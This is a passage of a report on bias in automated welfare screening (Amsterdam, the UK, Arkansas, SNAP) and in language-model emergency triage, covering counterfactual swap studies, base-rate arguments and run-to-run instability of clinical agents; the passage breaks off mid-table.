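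In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant, or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to replace the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcode. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

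The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations and had two weaknesses. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The model was therefore trained to predict the past judgement of city staff rather than fraud.

The city's Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed the project. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

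The city then tried the model on recent applications. Experts rechecked the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. The table below converts Lighthouse's percentages for the original model into numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group. The first row is calculated from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
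| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so they chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off (177 against 137). The measure understates the risk to an honest non-Dutch applicant because it divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigation. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the non-Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. But judged only by the share of flags that were mistaken, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, which is a real example of the conflict between fairness tests described in the first section.

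The model also wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias. The model therefore did not simply reproduce the caseworkers' bias, even though it had learned from the department's own investigations.

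To correct the model, the data team used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. In a common version of the method, the weight of a case depends on its group and its label:

weight = share of all cases with that label / share of the group's cases with that label

Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and past investigators found errors in 40 of the Western applicants' cases and 60 of the non-Western applicants' cases. Half of the 200 cases then have an error.

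| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error | 40 | 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no error | 60 | 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, error | 60 | 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no error | 40 | 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, both groups have the same error rate, so using characteristics that indicate a migration background improves the model's predictions less. Amsterdam adjusted its weights this way. The method cannot establish whether the original difference was real. Reweighting removes some of the effect of investigators' harshness if they had been harsher on non-Western applicants, but it removes accurate information if those applicants really did make more mistakes, perhaps because they filled in the form in a second language.

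In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the difference in how often a flag was mistaken had grown. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than people without children, and that gap had grown too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the results by migration background might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, at a disadvantage.

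Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. An enforcement officer checked each result, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register. The disparities returned, but mostly in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, without finding errors in a noticeably larger share of them.

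The model flagged too many applicants because it had learned from data in which more than half of the cases needed investigation, which made a cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is harder to explain. The correction may have suited the old cases better than the new ones, and chance may have contributed too, because there were only about 1,600 applications, split into groups. Lighthouse notes that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, which makes small differences between versions of the model unreliable.

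In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, although some of the project team wanted another year to improve the model. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Because the city tested the model before relying on it and stopped when the results were bad, far fewer people were exposed to harm than in the national scandal.

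The decision did not make the process fair, because screening went back to the caseworkers, and the city had just measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. De Zwart objected to the model's purpose and asked why the city did not build one to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply.

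### Advances on Universal Credit in the UK

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found disparities in a fraud model but kept using it. The model screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment, and those who cannot manage that long can ask for an advance, which the department recovers from later payments. Fraudsters can claim an advance under a false identity and disappear with the money. The model selects suspicious requests for a caseworker to examine.

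In December 2024 The Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis from that February, which the campaign group Public Law Project had obtained under freedom of information law. The analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how accurately the model selected people for investigation. The department had not yet analysed race, sex, religion or pregnancy. It also redacted which groups fared worse, saying fraudsters could use the information.

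The department argued that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, because a caseworker always makes the final decision after looking at all the information. It considered the tool reasonable and proportionate, given that fraud and error cost the benefits system an estimated £8 billion a year.

Having a caseworker make the decision is a safeguard against wrongful refusal, and it matters legally because some laws restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. It gives less protection against the harm caused by delay. People who ask for an advance are already short of money, so an extra check may leave them without food or heating for days, even if the caseworker approves the request. Human review also does not reliably remove bias, as the doctors' review in the care programme showed.

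The published finding doesn't prove unfair treatment either, because some disparity is unavoidable when fraud rates differ between groups, as in the first section's worked example. To judge whether a difference was acceptable, a reader would need its size and direction, and the department withheld both. Unlike the Dutch and Amsterdam figures, which can support an argument about what was fair, the British ones show only that differences existed.

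### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas introduced a system that calculated how many hours of help at home the state would pay for under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The system did not learn from data and had nothing to do with fraud. Nurses had previously set the hours for disabled and older people at their own discretion. Under the new system, a nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but a formula used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours.

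*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, Colin Lecher's 2018 article in The Verge, describes how the new assessment affected Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the assessment, although her condition had not improved, and the nurse could not tell her why.

Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, learned how the formula worked mainly by suing the state. Some small differences in the answers moved people between categories and greatly changed their hours. In one case, an assessor had recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee. The lawsuit also revealed that the software failed to account properly for diabetes, and that an error in how it handled cerebral palsy had affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

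Arkansas had a reasonable argument for the change. When nurses use their own judgement, two people with the same needs can get different amounts of care, whereas a formula gives the same result whenever the answers are the same. Some people's hours went up. But a nurse who misjudges cerebral palsy affects only her own clients, while the coding error affected people with that condition throughout the programme. They received less care than they needed because of their disability, which fits the definition of bias in this setting even though no model had learned a prejudice from old records.

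In 2018 a state judge blocked the system because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. The ruling concerned procedure, so it did not settle how many hours anyone should have received. The errors would have been easy to fix once found, but neither the clients nor the nurses could see the calculation.

### AI reviews of food-aid cases in the United States

US states are now using AI in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy food. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* lists Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have invested in tools to analyse cases and flag possible problems. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida lawmakers have provided for an AI eligibility check, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

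Michigan's tool is the one described in the most detail. In March 2026, David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a Senate subcommittee that it helps employees read cases line by line before the money goes out, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). It is meant to help them review far more cases than they could alone. The department reportedly said that in a perfect environment it could "scan every single case".

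The states have a strong financial reason to do this. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, while states run the programme. The 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes most states with high payment error rates pay part of the cost of benefits. The error rate is the share of benefit money that a state overpays or underpays, mostly through mistakes rather than fraud.

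| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. At that rate, a state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would owe $150 million. Small improvements near a threshold can save a lot of money. Going from 6.1% to 5.9% would save a state that size $50 million. Lieb (2026), in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, reports that nine states already have rates low enough to owe nothing when the payments start in October 2027. The others have another year to lower theirs.

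The rule is meant to encourage accuracy, and it counts both underpayments and overpayments. But it doesn't count wrongful refusals, because a state that refuses an eligible family makes no payment to check. The federal government tracks these refusals in a separate measure, which does not affect a state's share of the cost.

In a hypothetical example, a state pays 1,000 households $300 a month each. It pays 800 of them correctly but overpays the other 200, which have irregular wages like the father in the first section, by $120 each. The state then demands a letter from every employer of these 200 households, and 80 households fail to get the letters in time and lose their benefits.

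| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Households receiving benefits | 1,000 | 920 |
| Monthly benefits | $300,000 | $276,000 |
| Overpayments | $24,000 | $14,400 |
| Payment error rate | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| State's share of benefit costs | 10% | 0% |

The state's error rate has fallen because 80 households that were each entitled to $180 a month now get nothing, and it no longer owes $30,000 a month. It has not calculated anyone's benefit more accurately. An AI tool could produce this result even if its designers meant no harm. If they train or adjust it to find cases likely to contain payment errors, it will tend to flag households with irregular wages or frequent changes in who lives at home, because their benefits are hard to calculate. Whether those households suffer depends on what the agency does with the flag. A caseworker can correct the amount using information already in the file, or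 send another request for documents.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports research showing that one in three applicants is already turned down for not completing the process, rather than for being ineligible. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of federal quality-control data, says the changes states will make are likely to increase hunger, and argues that precise targeting of error-prone cases can limit the increase. Such targeting is also the best argument for the new tools. A good tool could direct staff to the few files that contain a mistake and spare everyone else an extra interview. It could also find underpayments, or catch an overpayment before a family has to pay it back. The Dutch tax service also aimed to catch overpayments early, but under its strict rules many of the checks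 led to debts.

No public evidence yet shows which of these outcomes is more common, and no published study appears to have measured whether the tools in Michigan, Nevada or West Virginia flag, delay or refuse people at different rates by ethnicity, language, disability or age. The financial incentive is real and harm to eligible people is plausible, but the evidence does not establish whether these systems are biased or fair. In Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), Rebecca Plevin, who investigated the tools for Proof News, points to the risks of automating a process in which confusion and accidental mistakes are common.

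Michigan has particular reason to be careful, because an earlier automated system there falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, cites reports of bankruptcies and suicides that followed, and says the state faced tens of millions of dollars in legal liability. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reported that the group asked the department in July for records on the SNAP tool. The group had learned of the tool from Knezek's testimony, after the department had started using it.

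## Do language models treat otherwise identical people differently?

Anyone with access to a language model can test whether it treats people differently by changing a patient's sex, ethnicity or housing status in the prompt and comparing the answers. Testing the scoring systems in the Netherlands, Britain and Arkansas was harder because it required years of records and, in some cases, a lawsuit or a freedom of information request.

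Most researchers who have tried these counterfactual swaps have found differences. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and reported that 15 of the 16 that tested for gender bias found it. That count doesn't show how large the differences are or whom they hurt, and studies that find no difference may be less likely to be published. The individual experiments are more informative, but their results differ on the direction of the bias.

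### Emergency cases under 32 labels

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) is one of the largest swap studies of emergency care. The researchers wrote 1,000 cases, half real and half invented, in 32 versions each that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. Nine models then produced more than 1.7 million answers about what to do next.

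*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes results showing that language models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ patients, the reported excess in mental health assessments was six- to sevenfold. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

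More urgent care helps patients whose illness others would have missed, but invasive procedures carry risks, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment takes hours and leaves an entry in the patient's record. Researchers have found the opposite pattern among nurses, who in one matched comparison gave African American patients lower urgency ratings and longer waits than white patients. This suggests the models did not simply copy human triage. They may have picked up a general association between these groups and poor health, but swapping patients' demographic details alone cannot confirm that.

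The imaging result is easier to connect to past care. Richer patients have had better access to scans, so a model trained on many medical records could learn to associate scans with wealth.

One model can also err in both directions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often but rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

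### Swapping a patient's sex

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, focused on sex and counted how many decisions changed in each direction. They took emergency records from a Boston hospital, which contain no names, and gave each patient an invented first name that fitted the patient's sex and ethnicity. They then copied each case with the opposite sex and a matching name, leaving the complaint, vital signs, history and medicines unchanged. Five models assigned an ESI level to both versions of 9,346 cases.

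The table converts their flip rates and ratios into numbers per 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Decisions that changed | Woman got the lower urgency | Man got the lower urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 120 | 82 | 38 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 117 | 67 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 99 | 52 | 47 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 127 | 61 | 66 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 438 | 210 | 228 |

Nemotron has by far the highest flip rate, but its changes went almost equally in both directions, with a slight disadvantage for men, so it is more erratic than biased against one sex. DeepSeek flipped about a quarter as often but harmed women much more, with a net 44 downgrades per 1,000 pairs. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the difference between the last two columns is small enough to be due to chance.

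Young and Matthews also replaced each patient's name with another from the same sex and ethnic group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. DeepSeek still changed 9.9% of its decisions, with no tilt towards either sex. Much of its 12.0% flip rate may therefore be a reaction to any change in the text, or random variation between runs, which is why the direction of the changes matters more than the flip rate.

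The gap between women and men was much larger for chest pain than on average. In the chest pain cases where DeepSeek rated the two differently, it gave the woman the lower urgency 91 times and the man 10 times. For Gemini the ratio was almost five to one. Chest pain, which includes the case of the 58-year-old woman in the first section who felt something heavy on her chest, was the most lopsided category for both models.

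Gemini's bias also varied with age. It slightly favoured women under 45, but over 65 it downgraded women about twice as often as men. Among people in hospital with a heart attack, by contrast, the gap in death rates between women and men is widest for the young and closes by the mid-seventies. An auditor looking only for the known human bias would have focused on younger women and could have missed the bias against older ones.

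These figures describe how models respond to short written cases, whereas a triage nurse also sees how the patient looks, walks and breathes. Young and Matthews included equal numbers from across the urgency levels, so their sample has many more critically ill patients than a normal waiting room, and the rates would differ in a real department. The models also weren't very good at the task, matching the nurse's level exactly in only 35% to 44% of cases.

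### When a likely diagnosis lowers the urgency

Young and Matthews measured how often the decision changed, but their design offers little evidence of why. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) used one set of symptoms and looked at the reasoning behind the answers. The patient has had two weeks of headache that painkillers do not relieve, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These are signs of raised pressure inside the skull. Wong changed only the patient's stated age and sex, and ran each version 30 times on each of three models. The table gives the share of runs in which the model sent the patient to an emergency department.

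| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every version, between 7 and 9 out of 10, but their diagnoses differed. For young women, they tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure in the skull with no tumour or clot behind it. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it through outpatient appointments, whereas a possible brain tumour calls for a scan without delay. In what Wong calls diagnostic substitution, the model picks a diagnosis typical of the patient's group, and that diagnosis then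 determines the urgency. This would also explain why the gap disappears at 65, when IIH is rare in both sexes.

Wong's data suggest that the label is only part of the explanation. Claude mentioned IIH for every 25-year-old, male or female. But it also listed a tumour or similar growth as a possibility in 97% of the men's runs, and it sent 97% of the men to emergency care. It diagnosed IIH in most 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to emergency care. GPT mentioned a growth for a third of the 25-year-old men and none of the women. In these two models, urgency seems to depend on whether a dangerous alternative is still being considered. Gemini does not fit this pattern, because it mentioned a growth for 87% of the 25-year-old women and sent none of them to emergency care. Wong observed which diagnoses and actions appeared together but did not hold the diagnosis fixed to see whether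 the urgency changed, so the mechanism is plausible but not proven.

The gap at age 25 is large enough to leave little doubt that it is real for these symptoms and these models, but how far it extends is unclear. Wong tested one complaint on the cheaper versions of each model, which a triage product would probably use, and the models had to answer without asking any questions first. Many of the replies that recommended a doctor's appointment also urged the woman to be seen promptly.

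Wong suggests that follow-up questions might reduce the bias, but *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. The study tested models at five points in a conversation between nurse and patient, and found that evidence after the opening complaint did not improve their triage. It did not compare the sexes, but a model whose triage does not improve with later answers is unlikely to correct an early guess based on the patient's sex.

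### Details that carry a stigma

Details in a patient's file other than sex and ethnicity can also affect how staff treat them. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested details such as drug use, psychiatric history and frequent visits. Unlike most swap studies, theirs can show which answer was right when two differ.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test that used real records from emergency departments at Stanford and in Boston. The researchers paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models chose which patient in each pair to prioritize, and with neutral records they chose correctly at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record and checked whether the choice changed.

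*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor turned the choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This description disadvantaged the patient to some degree in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies turned the choice away in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Stigmatizing wording always had a larger effect against the patient than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

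Part of the gap between neutral and stigmatizing wording may come from facts rather than stigma, because the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. One pair set "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" against "17 visits in the past 12 months". Another set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", and a doctor would want to know about heroin taken today. The more important result still holds because the outcome is known. However the models used the extra detail, it led them to pass over a patient who was about to get worse.

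Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skews models' decisions. Clinicians often use such language unintentionally. A nurse's irritated remark can stay in a patient's record, and an agent that reads the record before making a decision at a later visit will see it.

The psychiatric result also suggests a possible further harm from the pattern Omar and colleagues found. If a model refers LGBTQIA+ patients for mental health assessments they do not need, it may add the kind of entry to their records that later lowers their priority. No study has followed patients through both steps.

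### Summaries of care records

Researchers have run far fewer of these tests in social care than in emergency medicine. English councils base decisions about how much help older people get partly on long written records, which social workers have begun to summarize with language models. In the most detailed social care test, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in one London borough and made a version of each with the sex reversed. For example, "Mrs Smith", an 87-year-old with reduced mobility, became "Mr Smith", with the same flat and the same difficulty walking. Four models summarized both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

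Rickman had planned to use three programs that score how positive or negative a text is, but he dropped one because it gave the original records different scores when only the sex had changed.

Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries of men were more negative, more direct and more focused on physical and mental illness, while its summaries of women more often understated their needs. In an illustration from *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, the man's summary plainly stated his cognitive decline and risk of fractures, while the woman's described the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of Rickman's measures.

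A gloomier summary could help a man get more care, since a council is likely to offer more when it reads about serious illness. Rickman did not have social workers make decisions from the summaries, so the study shows only a difference in text that could plausibly lead to a difference in hours of help. Both models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. But they behaved differently when given the same records and instructions, so a council could have avoided this particular bias by choosing the model that did not show it.

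### Tests that found little or no difference

Llama 3 is not the only exception. Two of the five models Young and Matthews tested showed no reliable bias towards either sex. Jarrett and colleagues found that adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change. Because their experiment was large and did detect the effect of frequent visits, it provides some of the better evidence against racial bias in triage by these models.

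The Dallas result does not flatly contradict Omar and colleagues, who found that models tended to recommend more urgent care for Black patients. If a model in the Dallas experiment had the same tendency, describing the sicker patient as Black would have made it more likely to choose correctly, and the researchers would have counted no harm. The tasks also differ, because a model choosing between two patients cannot recommend an unnecessary procedure.

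OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which has advised the public since January 2026, also showed no clear demographic bias. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and presented each with 16 combinations of race, sex, obstacles to getting care and remarks by family or friends. The product could advise staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

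ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Results by sex were similar, and problems with insurance, transport or work had no significant effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the product shows "resistance to sociodemographic biases", but their data don't quite support that, because the true difference between Black and white patients could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 against them. In one case, a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), the advice wasn't urgent enough in four of eight runs when he was Black and one of eight when he was white. With so few runs, a gap of that size would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The study gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT Health has a very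 large racial bias, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The test gave much clearer evidence of errors that affected everyone. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within a day or two. This widely repeated figure comes from 64 responses to only four cases of two illnesses, and a worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such error in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Its errors came in cases where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found much lower rates for respiratory questions, with ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaging 4.7% of all cases and 8% of the high-risk ones. The products and cases differ, so the lower rates cannot be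 attributed to the newer model alone.

When family or friends played down the symptoms in a borderline case, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the new recommendations were still medically acceptable, but a test that varies only race and sex would miss this kind of disadvantage to people whose families do not take their illnesses seriously.

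*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models coped better than conventional machine learning with missing data and unfamiliar patients. But when the researchers swapped patients' sex and race together, the language models favored some groups over others in particular clinical situations. Replacing an older triage tool with a language model could therefore reduce some errors but introduce a new disparity.

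### Where the differences come from

Models learn some of their bias from the human decisions in their training records. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a method in which researchers train a model to reproduce the triage decisions of a hospital's nurses, then swap the patient's sex and check whether the model's answer changes. In a counterfactual study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, cited by Young and Matthews, identical patients received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the record described them as women. If a model imitates the nurses well, such a gap is mainly evidence about how the nurses make decisions, and a hospital that used the model for triage would reproduce the same disparity.

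General-purpose models also learn from textbooks, articles and web pages, some of which are wrong. *Same child, different risk* cites research in which four commercial models repeated discredited claims about biological differences between races.

Models can also be wrong about how common an illness is among men and women. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* asked several open models to write fictional patient records for 20 diseases and compared the ratio of men to women in them with real figures. For both versions of Llama 2, the ratio was significantly wrong for 18 of the 20 diseases. The exceptions were preeclampsia, which occurs only in pregnancy, and prostate cancer. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's associations match the statistics.

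Two models can show the same bias in response to different changes in a case. When Young and Matthews changed the word "female" to "male" but kept the name the same, DeepSeek favoured the male version. Gemini disadvantaged women only when the name and the sex changed together. The comparison for Gemini is less reliable because the researchers ran the two parts of that test through different hosting services.

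A model may treat patients differently even when it isn't given a name or sex. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 proxies, each in a positive and a negative version, and found that they can bring out bias in triage without any explicit label.

### When an illness really is commoner in one group

A different answer to identical symptoms can be medically justified, although it has so far counted against a model. Wong's case shows this, because IIH is much more common in young women. Doctors routinely use such facts, as they do with age when assessing chest pain.

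A calculation with invented numbers makes the dispute clearer. Suppose that among 100,000 women and 100,000 men aged 25, the symptoms in Wong's test have these causes in a year:

| Cause | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour or clot | 2 | 2 |
| IIH | 9 | 1 |
| Something less serious | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone with the symptoms | 21 | 13 |
| Chance of a tumour or clot | 9.5% | 15.4% |

In this example, women get just as many tumours and clots as men. But IIH gives many more women the same symptoms, so a model is correct if it has learned that a woman with these symptoms is less likely than a man to have a tumour.

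The argument for considering a patient's sex is that scans are scarce. An emergency department would need 21 visits by women to find two tumours or clots, but only 13 visits by men. If it can scan only some of these patients, it will find more tumours by scanning the men first. Ignoring group differences also harms patients in whichever group is at higher risk. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from their cases, all five models agreed less with the nurses. Age probably accounts for some of that drop, although their test removed all three details together.

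Suppose the department sets its cut-off for a scan at a 12% chance of a tumour or clot. Every man with the symptoms then gets a scan, and no woman does. The two men with tumours are treated in time, while the two women with tumours have to wait. The policy is efficient on average, but the only people it harms are women whose symptoms happen to match those of a more common illness.

Wong's reply is that triage should not depend on the most likely diagnosis at all. What matters is whether the patient needs an emergency assessment, and these symptoms call for one whatever the cause, because untreated IIH can permanently destroy a person's sight. This can be put in terms of expected harm:

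harm of waiting = sum over causes of P(cause | symptoms, group) × harm of delay for that cause

If delay does 100 units of harm with a tumour or clot, 20 with IIH and none with the rest, the average harm is (2 × 100 + 9 × 20) / 21 = 18.1 for a woman and (2 × 100 + 1 × 20) / 13 = 16.9 for a man. Weighting the base rates by harm therefore makes the woman's case slightly more urgent. On these assumptions, a model that sends her to an ordinary appointment is wrong because it accounts for how likely each illness is but not for the harm a delay would do. Wong did not ask any clinicians to judge the case, so the right answer rests on Wong's reading of the medical literature, but both sides of the argument could agree on it.

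The two approaches disagree when the more common illness is harmless. If delay did no harm in IIH, the averages would be 9.5 for a woman and 15.4 for a man. Someone who relies on base rates would again put the man first, while someone who goes by the worst plausible cause would treat both as urgent.

That second rule also has a drawback. A tumour is possible with almost any headache, and if every possible catastrophe counts, every patient is urgent and triage can no longer rank them. Something like this happened when Young and Matthews told Gemini to reason step by step through each patient's risks. It assigned the most urgent level to 93% of cases, and its agreement with the nurses fell almost to zero. The rule therefore has to exclude implausible catastrophes, and deciding which ones are implausible means judging their probability, which again depends on base rates.

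They matter much less there, however. If the department investigates any dangerous cause with at least a 1% chance, the woman's 9.5% and the man's 15.4% both qualify, so the difference between them has no effect. The department could still rule out a ruptured ectopic pregnancy in a man. A low threshold like this seems the most defensible position for illnesses where delay is dangerous and a check is fairly cheap, because a group's base rate rules out a cause only when that cause is very unlikely. The threshold is harder to apply when beds or scanners are so scarce that urgent patients must compete for them.

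The case for base rates also depends on the model having the right ones and weighting them correctly. The invented patient records show that its base rates may be wrong. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* shows how giving them too much weight can cause errors. A model had to choose which of two children was more seriously ill. It was right almost 90% of the time when an infant was the sicker child, but only half the time when an adolescent was sicker than an infant. The model had notes about both children, and these should have outweighed a general tendency to rate infants as sicker.

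Official statistics can mislead as well, because they leave out illnesses doctors missed. The race factor in the old kidney equation was also supposed to reflect a real difference between groups, but it overcorrected.

DeepSeek's results show how hard it can be to tell a sound use of base rates from a bias. It had the strongest tilt against women in Young and Matthews' study, yet among patients it gave the same level, the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points. Women with the same written details as men may have been less ill on average, and the model may have allowed for this correctly. Alternatively, the hospital's doctors may have admitted women less readily, in which case the comparison would hide the model's bias. Later deterioration, which Jarrett and colleagues used, is a closer measure of need than a doctor's decision to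 admit, but Young and Matthews did not trace what happened to the patients behind the 91 chest pain cases in which the woman was treated less favourably.

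## How can a test separate bias from random variation?

A language model picks each word partly at random, favouring more likely words, so the same case can lead to different decisions on different runs. Suppose an agent admits a patient called Emily, but discharges her when a tester changes the name to Lakisha. The name may be the reason, but the agent might also have discharged Emily on a second run. A flip rate includes both kinds of change. To interpret it, a tester needs to know the instability floor, which is how often the agent changes its decision when the same case is run again.

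An agent can make different changes to a patient's record when it repeats the same task. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital records system, five times each. With one small model, the orders varied within all 43 groups of runs that placed any. In 26 groups, the agent placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 it recorded a different code, dose or laboratory test. Larger models may vary less, but the benchmark's own score might not reflect these differences at all.

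### Measuring the floor

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often clinical agents make different decisions when given the same case again. Its test program, FairMedAgent, takes an agent through an invented patient's visit. The agent assigns an urgency level and orders tests, and the program returns fixed results. The agent then decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes, and writes up the visit.

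The researchers ran sixteen cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the study compared 4,320 pairs of decisions for its main model, which the software listed as Claude Haiku 4.5. The two decisions differed in 374 of those pairs, or 8.7%. The table shows this baseline rate for three of the six models tested.

| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
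|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 6.0% | 0% |
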